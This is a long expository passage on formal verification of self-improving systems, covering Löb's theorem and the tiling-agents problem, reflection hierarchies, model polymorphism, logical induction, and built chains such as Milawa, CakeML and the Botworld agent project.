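For a first chain, a fixed checker is probably the better choice, because people can audit it once and provers can keep improving without changes to it. If it is too slow, a Milawa-style replacement can speed up checking without strengthening the logic. Approval is harder when the successor itself relies on proofs in a logic at least as strong as the current system's, because the current system then has to judge whether that reasoning is sound.

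## Why a system cannot prove that its equal reasons soundly

People can predict a tank controller's behavior from its threshold. A more capable successor would work out for itself what to do in unforeseen situations, perhaps by finding proofs and acting on them. To approve this successor, the current system has to show that its reasoning is sound. Löb's theorem (1955) implies that the current system can't do this in general if both systems reason from the same axioms.

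### The Vingean principle

The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not predict its moves. If they could have, they would have been able to beat Kasparov themselves. But they knew how it searched through possible lines of play, and Arbital's *Vingean reflection* points out that this gave them good grounds for the more abstract belief that the search would produce moves aimed at winning.

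Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection* (2015) applies the same idea to self-improving AI. A system that could predict its smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. This is the Vingean principle, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The current system therefore can't check its successor's actions one at a time and has to reason about them in general terms, such as by trying to prove that all of them will be safe.

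The principle also applies to a system that does not change. A chess program deciding whether to search for another minute can't predict which move it will choose, because if it could, it wouldn't need the extra minute. It needs some general reason to expect that searching longer will improve its move.

### Where the parent's argument stalls

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies the problem in a simple model. A parent system considers building a child that works the same way, and the child may later build another, like tiles repeating across a floor. The parent takes an action only if it has proved that the action will achieve its goal or change nothing. The child follows the same criterion.

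Suppose both systems control the tank and use the same theory T, meaning the same axioms and rules of inference. Let Safe(a) mean that action a keeps the level at or below 100, now and later. Let □φ mean "T proves φ", where φ can be any statement. By reading the child's program, the parent can prove this:

- For every action a, if the child takes a, then □Safe(a).

To meet its own criterion, it needs this:

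- For every action a, if the child takes a, then Safe(a).

To get from □Safe(a), which says that T proves action a is safe, to Safe(a), the parent needs the reflection principle □Safe(a) → Safe(a). This principle seems reasonable to assume, because a theory whose axioms are true proves only true statements.

If the parent has already found a proof of Safe(a) in T, it has proved Safe(a) and doesn't need the principle. But to find such a proof for every action the child will take, the parent would have to know those actions in advance, which the Vingean principle rules out.

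### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb proved that a theory can establish this principle only for statements it can prove anyway:

**If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.**

The theorem holds for any theory that includes enough arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, includes more than enough.

Suppose that T proved □Safe(a) → Safe(a) for every action a, including installing the tank controller with t = 97. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that installing this controller is safe. But T also proves that the controller lets a level of 96 rise to 101, which makes installing it unsafe. T would therefore be inconsistent, and an inconsistent theory proves every statement.

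The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about □:

- **Fact A.** If T proves φ, then T also proves □φ. Checking a finished proof is a calculation, and T can carry out calculations.
- **Fact B.** T proves that if □(φ → ψ) and □φ, then □ψ. Someone with a proof of "if φ, then ψ" and a proof of φ can put them together and add one line.
- **Fact C.** T proves □φ → □□φ. This is Fact A again, but proved inside T.

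The proof also needs a sentence L that is equivalent, in T, to "if T proves L, then φ". Gödel showed how to construct such sentences by assigning a number to every formula and proof, so that statements about proofs became statements about whole numbers. A formula can then contain a description of itself, much as a program can print its own code.

Given L, the proof takes eleven lines.

| Line | T proves | Reason |
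|---|---|---|
| 1 | L → (□L → φ) | L is equivalent to □L → φ |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → φ)) | Fact A, applied to line 1 |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → φ) | Fact B, applied to line 2 |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | Fact B again, applied to the right side of line 3 |
| 5 | □L → □□L | Fact C |
| 6 | □L → □φ | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □φ → φ | The theorem's assumption |
| 8 | □L → φ | Lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | L | Line 8 is equivalent to L |
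| 10 | □L | Fact A, applied to line 9 |
| 11 | φ | Lines 8 and 10 |

Lines 1 to 6 show that a proof of L would lead to a proof of φ, whatever φ is. Line 7 lets T infer φ from a proof of φ. Line 8 is therefore "if T proves L, then φ", which is equivalent to L, so T has proved L. Once L has a proof, line 8 gives φ.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. If φ is the false statement 0 = 1, then □φ → φ means that T does not prove 0 = 1, i.e. that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proves its own consistency, it also proves 0 = 1. Fallenstein and Kumar use this case to show that no consistent proof system as strong as PA can prove the reflection principle for itself.

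Löb's theorem limits what T can prove about itself, but it gives no reason to doubt T. Nearly all mathematicians believe that whatever PA proves is true, and they can prove this using axioms stronger than PA's.

Löb's theorem also makes a looser test useless. Suppose the parent accepts an action if it is safe or if T proves that the action passes this same test. Then □Pass(a) → Pass(a) is true by definition, so the parent can rely on the child's proofs. But by Löb's theorem, T then proves Pass(a) for every action, including installing the controller with t = 97, so the test no longer excludes anything.

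### A chain that runs out

A theory can prove a reflection principle for a weaker theory, so a parent can approve a child that reasons from weaker axioms. Let T0 be PA. Let T1, or PA+1, be PA plus the principle that whatever PA proves is true. More exactly, for every property φ and number n, T1 has an axiom stating that if PA proves φ(n), then φ(n). T2 adds the same principle for T1, and T3 adds it for T2. None of them has such a principle for its own proofs, so Löb's theorem does not make them inconsistent.

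Suppose the first system uses T3. The chain then runs as follows:

1. The T3 system considers a successor that acts only on T2 proofs of safety. T3 proves that whatever T2 proves is true, so the T3 system can prove that everything the successor does will be safe, including installing a successor of its own. It approves the T2 system.
2. The T2 system approves a T1 system in the same way.
3. The T1 system approves a T0 system, which reasons in PA.

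The T0 system can't approve another system that acts on PA proofs, because PA can't prove that everything it proves is true. The T0 system can keep running unchanged, or install something whose safety it can prove directly, such as a threshold controller. It could also approve a system that uses only a fragment of PA, but each successor would then need a weaker fragment than the last, and the fragments would eventually run out.

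Starting with T1,000,000 would allow a million replacements. The first system could instead use a theory that contains the axioms of every Tₙ, but its successor would have to use some particular Tₙ, leaving n replacements. Extending the numbering beyond the whole numbers with infinite ordinals doesn't remove the limit, because every descending sequence of ordinals comes to an end.

Each step down also loses some theorems. A well-known example involves a number sequence that Reuben Goodstein described in 1944. It starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way. The first step replaces every 2 with a 3 and subtracts 1. The next step rewrites the result in powers of 3, replaces every 3 with a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60 and reaches 0 only after a number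 of steps that has more than 121 million digits.

For any particular starting number, PA can prove that the sequence reaches 0. Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove this for all starting numbers at once. PA+1 can, because PA proves that it has a proof for each starting number, and PA+1 adds the assumption that whatever PA proves is true. So a system using PA+1 could approve a program that computes the sequence from any starting number until it reaches 0, on the grounds that the program always finishes. Its successor could not approve the program on those grounds, because it uses only PA.

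In practice, this loss seems small. People who verify software rarely need anything that PA+1 proves and PA doesn't, and they are unlikely to notice the difference between T1,000,000 and T999,999. If they know roughly how many replacements they want, they can start with a theory high enough in the sequence to allow that many. The objection to descent is mainly theoretical, since an account of self-improvement is strange if a system can approve only successors that reason from weaker axioms than its own.

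Yudkowsky and Herreshoff treated the difficulty as a gap in the theory of how a system could rationally approve of its own way of reasoning. They did not claim that it would block AI. Much of this work took place at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. In the abstract of their paper, reproduced in MIRI's *New report*, Fallenstein and Soares say that real-world systems are unlikely to act entirely on formal proofs. Because formal proof seemed the best available model of abstract reasoning, they studied systems that do.

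### Logical strength and search ability

The T2 system can be far more capable than the T3 system that approves it. A theory's logical strength determines which statements are provable, and a prover's search ability determines which of those proofs it finds and how quickly.

Two provers can both use PA but search for proofs differently. One goes through every string of symbols in order and checks whether it is a proof, while the other is an AI that finds most useful proofs within a second. Given unlimited time, the slow prover would find every proof the AI finds, even if most of them took it longer than the age of the universe. In Löb's theorem, □φ means only that a proof of φ exists, so the theorem applies to both provers equally.

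A system that uses PA+1 can prove once, even with a poor prover, that everything PA proves is true. This makes successors that use PA easier to approve, because the result applies to every prover that uses PA, including one a million times faster than the system's own. But a slow successor is no easier to approve than a fast one if it uses the same axioms as the current system.

In a verification chain, the provers can therefore improve at every replacement while the axioms get weaker or stay the same. However, Gödel pointed out in 1936 that stronger axioms can also make some proofs much shorter, so a prover with weaker axioms may have to search much longer to prove some theorems that are still provable.

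### When the obstacle applies

The Löbian obstacle arises when a system must approve a successor that will act on proofs that don't exist yet and that nothing outside the successor will check.

The obstacle does not arise for the controller with t = 95, because the current system already has the proof that this controller is safe. It also does not arise when a successor must submit each concrete proof to the original checker, as in the fixed-checker design, because the current system then only has to confirm that the approval step is unchanged.

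In that design, people still have to take the step from "proved" to "true" when they verify the first system, and they need assumptions stronger than the checker's own logic. Several interactive theorem provers use higher-order logic (HOL). To prove that every theorem of HOL is true, Fallenstein and Kumar assume that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. Such a cardinal is an infinite size too large to reach from smaller sizes by the usual operations of set theory, such as collecting all the subsets of a set. If the standard axioms of set theory are consistent, they can't prove that one exists.

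People therefore go down one level in logical strength, from their own assumptions to the checker's logic. They do this only once, no matter how many successors follow.

For a chain built this way, the main lesson of Löb's theorem is that the design should not require a system to prove that its equal reasons soundly. The theorem matters more if successors are allowed to choose their own checkers, or if they can act faster than any outside checker can follow.

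### Trusting too much

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows that, in one formal model, a simple approach either runs into the Löbian obstacle, where a system can't justify even an obviously safe rewrite, or avoids it but leads to the procrastination paradox, where the system puts off an important task forever.

Suppose the tank needs cleaning eventually, but the day doesn't matter. Each morning the current system can either clean it or leave the job to its successor. Suppose every system may assume that whatever its successor proves is true. The system reasons that its successor will go ahead with a plan only if it has proved that the tank eventually gets cleaned, so the tank will get cleaned and there is no need to do it today. Every later system reasons the same way. No system ever cleans the tank, although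 each had what looked like a proof that one would.

A fixed deadline stops systems from passing on a task indefinitely, because the system in charge on the last day has no successor. Limits on trust can be useful for the same reason. A counter that limits the number of replacements eventually ends the chain, but it also keeps systems from putting off a task forever.

To keep successors from getting weaker, the theories can be numbered upward, so that T0 has a reflection principle for T1, T1 has one for T2, and so on without end. This would let each system approve a successor as strong as itself, but the simple version is inconsistent. Raising every theory's number in a T0 proof by 1 turns it into a T1 proof, and T0 can prove that this always works. T0 therefore proves that T1 proves whatever T0 proves. Since T0 also proves that whatever T1 proves is true, it proves that whatever T0 proves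 is true, and by Löb's theorem T0 is inconsistent.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff give a version that works. At each level n, the principle applies only if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory. T0 can check this condition for any particular n but can't prove it for every n, so the argument that raised every number by 1 no longer works. All the theories trust PA, and none has to be weaker than the one before.

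The drawback is that T0 proves something almost certainly false. It can prove that if the condition held at every level, T0 would be inconsistent in the way just described. It therefore proves that the condition fails somewhere, which means that ZF contains a contradiction.

How much harm this does depends on the specification. If T0 proves that a tank never overflows, the tank never overflows. A finite calculation would show any overflow, and T0 could carry out that calculation and would then contradict itself. But T0's proofs that something eventually happens are no longer reliable. For example, T0 proves that a program searching for a contradiction in ZF will one day stop, so a successor could schedule the tank's cleaning for when the program stops. If ZF is consistent, the tank would never be cleaned.

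### Model polymorphism

Another approach is to count down from an unspecified number. In the version that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call parametric polymorphism, the theory has an extra symbol κ for a whole number whose value the axioms don't determine. The theory also includes the principle that if κ is greater than 0 and the theory proves φ, then φ is true with κ − 1 in place of κ.

Parent and child use the same theory. If the child proves that an action is safe for κ more steps, the parent can conclude that it is safe for κ − 1 steps, as long as κ is greater than 0. People reasoning outside the theory can show by induction that κ can have any value, such as a million. If κ is 0, the added principle has no effect, so the theory is consistent with that value. If the theory is true when κ is n, then whatever it proves is true for n, which is what the principle requires when κ is n + 1.

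The systems themselves can never prove that κ is greater than 0, so they have to attach that condition to every conclusion that relies on trust. It is also unclear what κ would mean for a system deciding whether to open a valve.

Model polymorphism, which Fallenstein and Kumar credit to Fallenstein and Soares's 2015 paper and later implemented, replaces κ with a series of larger and larger infinite sets. Safe(n, v) again means that v and the versions it permits behave safely for n updates. LCA(n), for "large cardinal assumption", means that there are n strongly inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the last. (The exact definition also requires that the smallest set can hold the basic objects of the logic.) The principle is:

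```
If HOL proves   for every n, LCA(n)     → Safe(n, v)
then            for every n, LCA(n + 1) → Safe(n, v)
```

Concluding that a statement is true because HOL proves it requires assuming one more large cardinal outside the logic than the proof assumes inside it. As before, each update requires an additional assumption of this kind.

Suppose the initial system, v₀, accepts an update v only with a proof that, for every n, LCA(n) → Safe(n, v). As before, v₀ is safe for three updates if every v that it accepts is safe for two. If LCA(3) holds, the principle gives Safe(2, v) for every accepted v, and therefore Safe(3, v₀).

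The same argument shows that LCA(n) → Safe(n, v₀) for every n. This is the condition that v₀'s successors must meet, so a successor with the same replacement mechanism can pass the test even though it will later approve successors of its own. Each update needs one more cardinal and leaves one fewer update to cover, so the two changes cancel out.

At the top, people still have to assume LCA(n) for every n. Fallenstein and Kumar show that this follows if one adds a Mahlo cardinal to the standard axioms of set theory. A Mahlo cardinal is so large that the number of strongly inaccessible cardinals below it equals the cardinal itself. Set theorists often make this assumption, and nobody has derived a contradiction from it since Paul Mahlo described such cardinals in 1911. An engineer probably has more reason to worry about the specification or the hardware, but the argument gives no guarantee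 to anyone who rejects the assumption.

### A permanently fixed level

The simplest solution is to keep the fixed checker permanently, which restricts how a successor may act. The successor can reason by any method, but every decision that the specification covers needs an explicit proof in the approved logic. A system that makes a thousand decisions a second needs a thousand proofs a second, or a general proof that covers them in advance. If the successor finds a faster method of reasoning that it can't translate into the approved logic, it can't act on the results.

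A fixed level also rules out a successor that would reason more reliably because it uses better axioms. This seems acceptable for a system with a limited task, but less so for one that people expect to improve itself without limit, since the fixed level may eventually hold it back.

### Probabilities in place of proofs

Löb's theorem concerns what a theory can prove with certainty. Armstrong observed in 2013 that it doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he didn't use this to build a system that could trust its successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) attempts to do so. Line 7 of the proof above suggests why probabilistic reasoning might make this possible. The line uses "if T proves φ, then φ" as a premise, and a system that considers this only 99% likely can't state it as proved.

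A system that reasons in this way needs probabilities for mathematical statements it hasn't settled yet. In ordinary probability theory, someone who is sure of the axioms must be sure of everything that follows from them, which no real system can manage. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) relaxes this requirement. Its algorithm works like a market in which a share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is provable and nothing if it is disprovable. The current price is the statement's probability. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

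This gives the algorithm a kind of trust in its future self. Suppose that, for a certain kind of statement, its present price always stayed well below 90 cents, even given that its later price would be above 90 cents. A trader could exploit the difference repeatedly, so the gap has to close in the long run. The algorithm comes to consider a statement about 90% likely now, given that it will later consider it at least 90% likely, without having to prove that its later judgment is correct. According to the Future of Life Institute (2019), Kumar thought that this method might be a satisfying solution to the problem of self-reference.

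The guarantee applies only in the long run, though, and sets no time by which the probabilities become reliable. The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Demski and colleagues add that its early beliefs can be almost anything, which is a problem for a system that must judge its successors by those beliefs. At any moment, the algorithm has assigned probabilities to only finitely many statements. A statement listing all of those probabilities would be longer than any of those statements, so the algorithm has no probability for a complete description of its own beliefs.

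Demski and colleagues then ask when a system that maximizes expected utility would want to change its own later decisions. They study two versions of updateless decision theory, in which a system chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance. In one version, the system works out its response to every possible situation in a single calculation. Such a system has no reason to modify itself, as long as its outcomes depend only on what it does, not on how it decides. But this result has little to do with trust, because the system never has to rely on a decision it hasn't yet worked out.

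In the other version, the system makes one decision at a time, which is more realistic but can go wrong. Suppose the system must choose twice between pressing a red button and a green one, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it expects to choose red on the other press, it will choose red on this one too and get $5 instead of $10. Such a system would have a good reason to modify itself.

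The paper's main theorem sets such cases aside by assumption. Suppose the system can decide today to force a certain choice tomorrow. The argument that it has nothing to gain goes like this:

1. Forcing the choice is worth exactly as much as leaving tomorrow's self alone and having it make that choice anyway.
2. This is worth no more than the best choice available tomorrow.
3. The system expects that letting tomorrow's self pick the best option will be worth at least as much as that best choice.
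4. The system is certain that tomorrow's self will choose by the same rule, so it loses nothing by leaving it alone.

The system doesn't need to know what it will choose tomorrow, so the result satisfies the Vingean principle. But step 3 assumes a great deal. Demski and colleagues admit that it is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The theorem also covers only modifications that change a single later choice and don't lead to further modifications, whereas replacing an AI system would change a vast number of choices.

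A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, allows for errors in step 3. If the system may undervalue tomorrow's choice by up to $2, forcing a choice can seem as much as $2 better than leaving it alone. The error remains through the rest of the argument but doesn't grow. Even so, the system will reliably leave itself alone only if it learns to reduce the error to zero at the same rate for every possible modification.

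These results would not yet replace the proof in a verification chain, because they concern whether a system would choose to change itself, given its own estimates and goals. A system with harmful goals could also satisfy the theorem, and it would then not choose to improve those goals.

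## Chains that have been built or attempted

Some of these designs exist as working software. The theorem prover Milawa is a chain of eleven proof checkers, each of which checked a proof about its successor before the successor took over. The compiler CakeML has translated itself into low-level code, with a proof that the translation is correct. Kumar and Fallenstein tried to build something closer to the AI proposal, an agent in a simulated world that could replace itself with a provably safe successor. Important parts were still missing as of their last progress report, in January 2017.

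### Milawa's eleven checkers

Jared Davis built Milawa for his dissertation, *A self-verifying theorem prover* (2009), to get around a tradeoff between the simplicity of a proof checker and the length of the proofs it needs. A checker that accepts only the most basic steps is simple enough for people to inspect, but its proofs are enormously long. Accepting larger steps makes the proofs much shorter but requires a complicated program that may contain errors.

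Milawa begins with a simple checker, Level 1, which takes up the first 800 lines of a 1,700-line Lisp kernel. The rest of the kernel keeps track of definitions and theorems and handles requests to change the checker. Level 1 accepts a line of a proof only if it is an axiom or an earlier theorem, or follows from other lines by a basic rule. One rule allows a proof to include "not A, or A" for any statement A. Another, called cut, derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A, or C".

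Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, use these two rules to swap the halves of an "or":

1. A or B (already proved)
2. not A, or A (basic rule)
3. B or A (cut, applied to lines 1 and 2, with A in place of C)

Level 2 accepts the swap as a single step. It adds 26 such rules, and one Level 2 step can replace eight or more Level 1 steps. Later levels accept much larger steps. Level 6 can split a problem into cases, and Level 10 can simplify an expression using theorems that hold only under certain conditions. Level 11 can run a series of proof-finding methods as one step, which makes it a theorem prover.

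Davis and Myreen measured the effect by building the same proof at each level. The proof is about the part of Milawa that evaluates expressions. The proof sizes below are measured in pairs, the units from which Lisp builds its data.

| Level | Steps it adds | Size of proof (million pairs) | Time to check (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic rules of the logic | Too large to build | – |
| 2 | Simple rules for "or" and "not" | 8,289 | 31,451 |
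| 4 | Groundwork for later levels | 1,117 | 2,816 |
| 7 | Full case splitting | 222 | 1,874 |
| 9 | Simplification with unconditional theorems | 129 | 440 |
| 11 | All remaining methods | 27 | 163 |

Checking the proof took almost nine hours at Level 2 and less than three minutes at Level 11. The attempt to build the proof at Level 1 failed after using more than 25 gigabytes of memory. The gains vary by level and by proof. For example, Level 5 took slightly longer than Level 4 to check this one.

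### How one checker approves the next

In pseudocode, the kernel's command for changing the checker comes to this:

```
switch(new_checker):
    if fidelity_claim(new_checker) in theorems:
        checker = new_checker
    else:
        stop with an error
```

The fidelity claim is that whenever the new checker accepts a proof of a statement, a Level 1 proof of that statement exists. The current checker must already have accepted a proof of this claim, so Level 1 checks the proof for Level 2, Level 2 checks the proof for Level 3, and so on up to Level 11.

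To prove the claim for the rule that swaps "A or B", Davis wrote a short program that produces the three Level 1 lines above. He then proved that, given any valid proof of an "or" statement, the program's output is a valid Level 1 proof with the right conclusion. Level 2 can make the swap in one step, without running the program, because the longer Level 1 proof is known to exist.

The more complicated methods needed the same treatment. For the part that simplifies expressions, Davis wrote a slow version that records every step in enough detail to turn the record into a Level 1 proof. He then proved that the fast version, which keeps no record, always gets the same result.

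Davis first planned the argument in ACL2, an established theorem prover that Milawa resembles, rather than working up from Level 1 by hand. He then used Level 11, the most capable system in the chain, to prove the fidelity claim for every level, including the claim that justified using Level 11 itself. He did this without trusting Level 11, and a program translated each proof into the steps of the level below.

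Translating everything directly into Level 1 steps would have avoided the intermediate levels, but the proofs became overwhelmingly large. Even the proof for Level 2, which adds only simple rules, takes up 1.7 gigabytes and includes 4,188 theorems, most of them general groundwork. The proofs for the whole chain contain 13,563 theorems and take up 8.4 gigabytes.

The fidelity claim protects only against a checker that accepts too much. Davis and Myreen point out that a checker that rejected every proof would satisfy the claim and be safe, but useless. Davis chose what each level should add by measuring which kinds of steps made the proofs long.

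### Why the Löbian obstacle does not stop Milawa

The Löbian obstacle concerns proving that an equally strong system is sound, and Milawa's levels never have to prove this about each other. If □₁φ means that Level 1 can prove φ, and □₂φ means that Level 2 can, then the fidelity claim for Level 2 is:

□₂φ → □₁φ

This concerns only which proofs exist, so Level 1 can prove it by reasoning about programs that convert one kind of proof into the other, without having to prove □₁φ → φ.

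People still have to show from outside the system that Level 1 is sound. If it is, its proof of the fidelity claim means that Level 2 is sound too. The same reasoning applies at each later level, so trusting Level 11 requires trusting only Level 1. However, the higher levels can prove only what Level 1 could also prove at greater length.

### From the kernel to machine code

The fidelity claim is about a mathematical function, but the computer runs a Lisp program, so even a flawless proof would not help if the program did something else. Milawa's kernel therefore also passes each new function definition to Lisp, so that the program it runs matches the function in the proof. This still relies on the software that runs Lisp, which is typically far larger than the kernel. Davis and Myreen put the source code of such systems for Lisp and a similar language at about 15 to 50 megabytes.

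They wrote a smaller system, Jitawa, to run Milawa. Jitawa translates new functions into machine code as they arrive, which Milawa needs because each new checker is a function that did not exist when the kernel started. Jitawa consists of 8,200 verified x86 instructions, plus a few hundred unverified lines of code that reserve memory and start it.

Davis and Myreen used the theorem prover HOL4 to prove that Milawa's logic is sound, that the kernel follows the logic, and that Jitawa runs the kernel correctly. HOL4's logic is stronger than Milawa's, so it can prove Milawa's logic sound directly. They combined the results into one theorem, which covers everything from the meaning of a formula to the bytes the processor executes. On Jitawa, the kernel either stops with an error message or prints only true statements.

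A program that always stopped with an error message would also satisfy that theorem. Davis and Myreen ruled this out by running the whole chain, from Level 1 to Level 11, which took five days. The same run would have taken about 15 hours on a leading conventional Lisp system, but that system has no proof that it works.

The verification uncovered two minor bugs in the kernel that many careful readers had missed. One was a harmless omission from a table, and the other made the kernel accept badly formed definitions. Neither seems to have allowed a false theorem. Milawa and Jitawa together took about four person-years to develop and verify. Davis and Myreen expected a mainstream theorem prover to be considerably harder, because they had kept Milawa's logic and programming language unusually simple and similar to each other.

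### A compiler that compiles itself

A compiler translates the code people write into instructions for a processor. A verified compiler comes with a proof that the translation always behaves like the original program. But the verified compiler must itself be compiled, and if people use an ordinary compiler for this, an error in that compiler can introduce errors into the verified one.

Kumar (2016), in *Self-compilation and self-verification*, describes how the CakeML project avoided this problem. CakeML is a programming language that includes much of Standard ML, an established language that resembles the logic of HOL4. The project's researchers defined their compiler as a function in HOL4 and had HOL4 calculate what the compiler produces when its input is its own code. Three theorems give the result:

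1. **Correctness.** For every program, the compiler's output behaves like its input.
2. **Certificate.** A particular CakeML program carries out the compiler function. HOL4 generates this program, which has 247 declarations, along with the proof.
3. **Bootstrapping.** When the compiler function receives that program as its input, its output is a particular list of low-level instructions.

The first theorem shows that the instructions behave like the CakeML program, and the second shows that the program behaves like the compiler. The instructions are therefore a correct compiler, and people can run them without needing another compiler to produce them. The project also verified the software that turns these instructions into machine code and runs them.

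HOL4's kernel has to check every step of the calculation, so the calculation is much slower than running the compiler normally, but it only has to be done once. Kumar contrasts this with an earlier project whose researchers ran their compiler in the usual way and reviewed the output by hand, because they considered it risky to trust a calculation inside a theorem prover. He considers the calculation much more trustworthy than the review.

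### One theorem for any number of compilations

Adam Chlipala, who works on verified compilers, uses them as a small model of self-improving AI. In *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers* (2026), he imagines a compiler that repeatedly compiles itself, each time producing a version that runs faster or uses less memory, with one correctness theorem covering the whole series.

For simplicity, suppose the compiler turns programs into faster programs in the same language. Call the original compiler c₀, and let c₁ be what it produces from its own code. The argument is:

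1. People prove that c₀ is correct, so its translation of any program gives the same outputs as that program.
2. Since c₀ is itself a program, its translation c₁ gives the same outputs as c₀.
3. The outputs of c₀ are correct translations, so the outputs of c₁ are too. This makes c₁ a correct compiler.

If c₁ then compiles itself to produce c₂, the same argument applies, and by induction it applies to every later version, so nobody has to write a new proof. In the tank example, by contrast, each new controller needed its own proof because its behavior differed from the old one's.

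But this version of the argument limits how much the compiler can improve. If c₁ gives exactly the same outputs as c₀, it runs faster, but the programs it produces are no more efficient.

Compilers can escape this limit because a program has many correct translations. If the specification requires only that the output be one of them, a compiler can search for a good one. A faster version of the compiler can then try more translations in the same time and may find better ones, including a better translation of its own source code. The induction still works because every translation the search can return is correct.

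### Chlipala's challenge problem

Few verified compilers can compile themselves. CompCert, the best known, compiles C but is written in the language of the theorem prover Rocq. Chlipala's project, Fiat Cryptography, includes a compiler for part of Rocq's language, but that part is too limited to write the compiler in. He says CakeML is probably the most prominent verified compiler that can compile itself.

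He argues that existing verified compilers also lack two features that a realistic model of self-improvement would need. They search through relatively few possible programs, whereas engineers improving the software behind AI often have to try many designs to find a good one. Verified compilers also make little use of parallelism, which means running many parts of a calculation at once. Parallelism matters because large searches take a lot of computation, and most computer scientists expect further gains in computing speed to depend on it.

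Chlipala's challenge is to build a compiler that can compile itself and that uses parallel computing on the scale of deep learning to make better decisions. People would have to verify that it translates correctly and meets any other requirements that turn out to matter. He chose compilers because they already help improve themselves and have an unusually clear standard of correctness. They are also valuable because better translations reduce the hardware that AI companies need, and experimenting with a compiler carries little risk of catastrophe.

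Because the prover and checker are separate, the search could be added as an untrusted program that runs on thousands of processors and proposes translations, each with a proof that it behaves like the original. These proofs would show that the output is correct, but they would not cover everything the compiler does while running. Chlipala also wants to prevent the compiler from leaking confidential code, for example through its response time, so the proof of the compiler would have to cover at least part of the search.

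### A theorem prover that checks its own correctness

CakeML was also meant to support a theorem prover that could verify itself. *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, by Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, describes higher-order logic (HOL) within the HOL4 prover and proves that its rules are sound. It also proves that a CakeML version of the kernel of HOL Light, another prover for the same logic, follows those rules. John Harrison had earlier proved a similar result that left out the rules for making new definitions, which every large proof needs.

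Unlike Milawa's logic, HOL is as strong as the logic of the prover used to verify it, so the proof that HOL is sound needs an extra assumption about large sets.

Kumar also planned to have the verified kernel check the finished proof about its own machine code. He acknowledged that this could not settle whether the kernel was sound, because an unsound kernel might wrongly accept a proof of its own correctness. He still thought it would add to other evidence for trusting the prover and help researchers tackle larger projects. Such proofs were also difficult to replay in another checker, because including every basic step made them extremely large.

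In January 2017, Kumar and Fallenstein listed this self-verifying prover, which they called Candle, as work in progress. Their attempt to build a self-replacing agent depended on it.

### The Botworld agent

Botworld is a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change in steps according to fixed rules. It contains robots that can build, inspect, reprogram and destroy one another. A robot's program is part of the world, so the same rules cover replacing it.

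The task was to build a robot that could replace its program with a provably safe one. "Safe" could mean, for example, that a certain robot never comes to harm. Each version would use the suggester-verifier design. The researchers planned to use model polymorphism for successors that would rely on proofs of their own. This technique requires one more large-cardinal assumption for each update.

This approach existed only in theory. According to MIRI's *New paper*, Fallenstein worried that studying the theory alone would give researchers a poor sense of where the engineering difficulties lay. The Future of Life Institute gave Kumar and Fallenstein a $36,750 grant to find out whether all the details worked and how hard they were to implement. They also hoped to encourage theorem prover developers to support this kind of reasoning.

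By January 2017 they had reached the following stage:

| Component | State |
|---|---|
| CakeML, with a verified compiler | Finished |
| Translation from HOL to CakeML | Finished |
| Translation from HOL to Candle | Finished |
| Exact description of Botworld in HOL | Finished |
| Design of the suggester and verifier | Finished |
| Candle | In progress |
| Software library for model polymorphism | In progress |
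| Proof that the suggester-verifier program is correct | Partly finished |

The unfinished proof was the one that would have shown that the agent was safe.

### Running a program that arrives later

One difficulty was the first line of the approval step, which runs the suggester. This is a single instruction on paper, but in a real programming language the suggester arrives as data, and the agent needs a way to turn that data into a running program.

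Kumar and Fallenstein copied the suggester's code into the agent's program before compiling it. This requires knowing the suggester in advance and produces a different program for each one. The alternative was to give CakeML an instruction that runs any code it is given. The proof about the language would then have to cover programs that add new code to themselves while running, and in 2017 researchers were still working out how to define and verify this.

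Davis and Myreen had already solved a version of this problem with Jitawa, which compiles each new checker as it arrives, but Jitawa's language is far smaller than CakeML. CakeML also had a verified program that accepted and ran new code typed by a user, but that ability was part of the surrounding software, so programs written in CakeML couldn't use it.

### A library that slowed down

The other difficulty concerned the step from "HOL proves φ" to "φ". Fallenstein and Kumar had written a software library for this step in 2015. It works with two copies of the logic. People prove theorems in the outer HOL and describe the inner HOL as a mathematical object.

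Suppose inner HOL proves a statement about Suc, the function that adds 1 to a number. By the soundness theorem, the statement is true under every interpretation that satisfies the inner theory's axioms. But in inner HOL, "Suc" is only a string of letters. To draw a conclusion about actual numbers, the library has to construct an interpretation in which the inner "Suc" corresponds to the outer function, and prove that it does.

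It has to do the same for all the definitions involved in the statement, in the order people introduced them. Some definitions apply to many types of object. For example, a function that gives the length of a list works for lists of numbers and lists of robots, and each use needs its own correspondence. According to MIRI, this flexibility, called polymorphism, caused the most important difficulties that the earlier theory had not revealed.

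Doubling the number of definitions more than doubled the time the library needed. This was a serious problem for the Botworld agent, because even a proof that one robot stays unharmed must include a complete description of Botworld, a way of scoring its outcomes and the machinery for model polymorphism. All of these had to be defined in the copy of the logic that Candle used.

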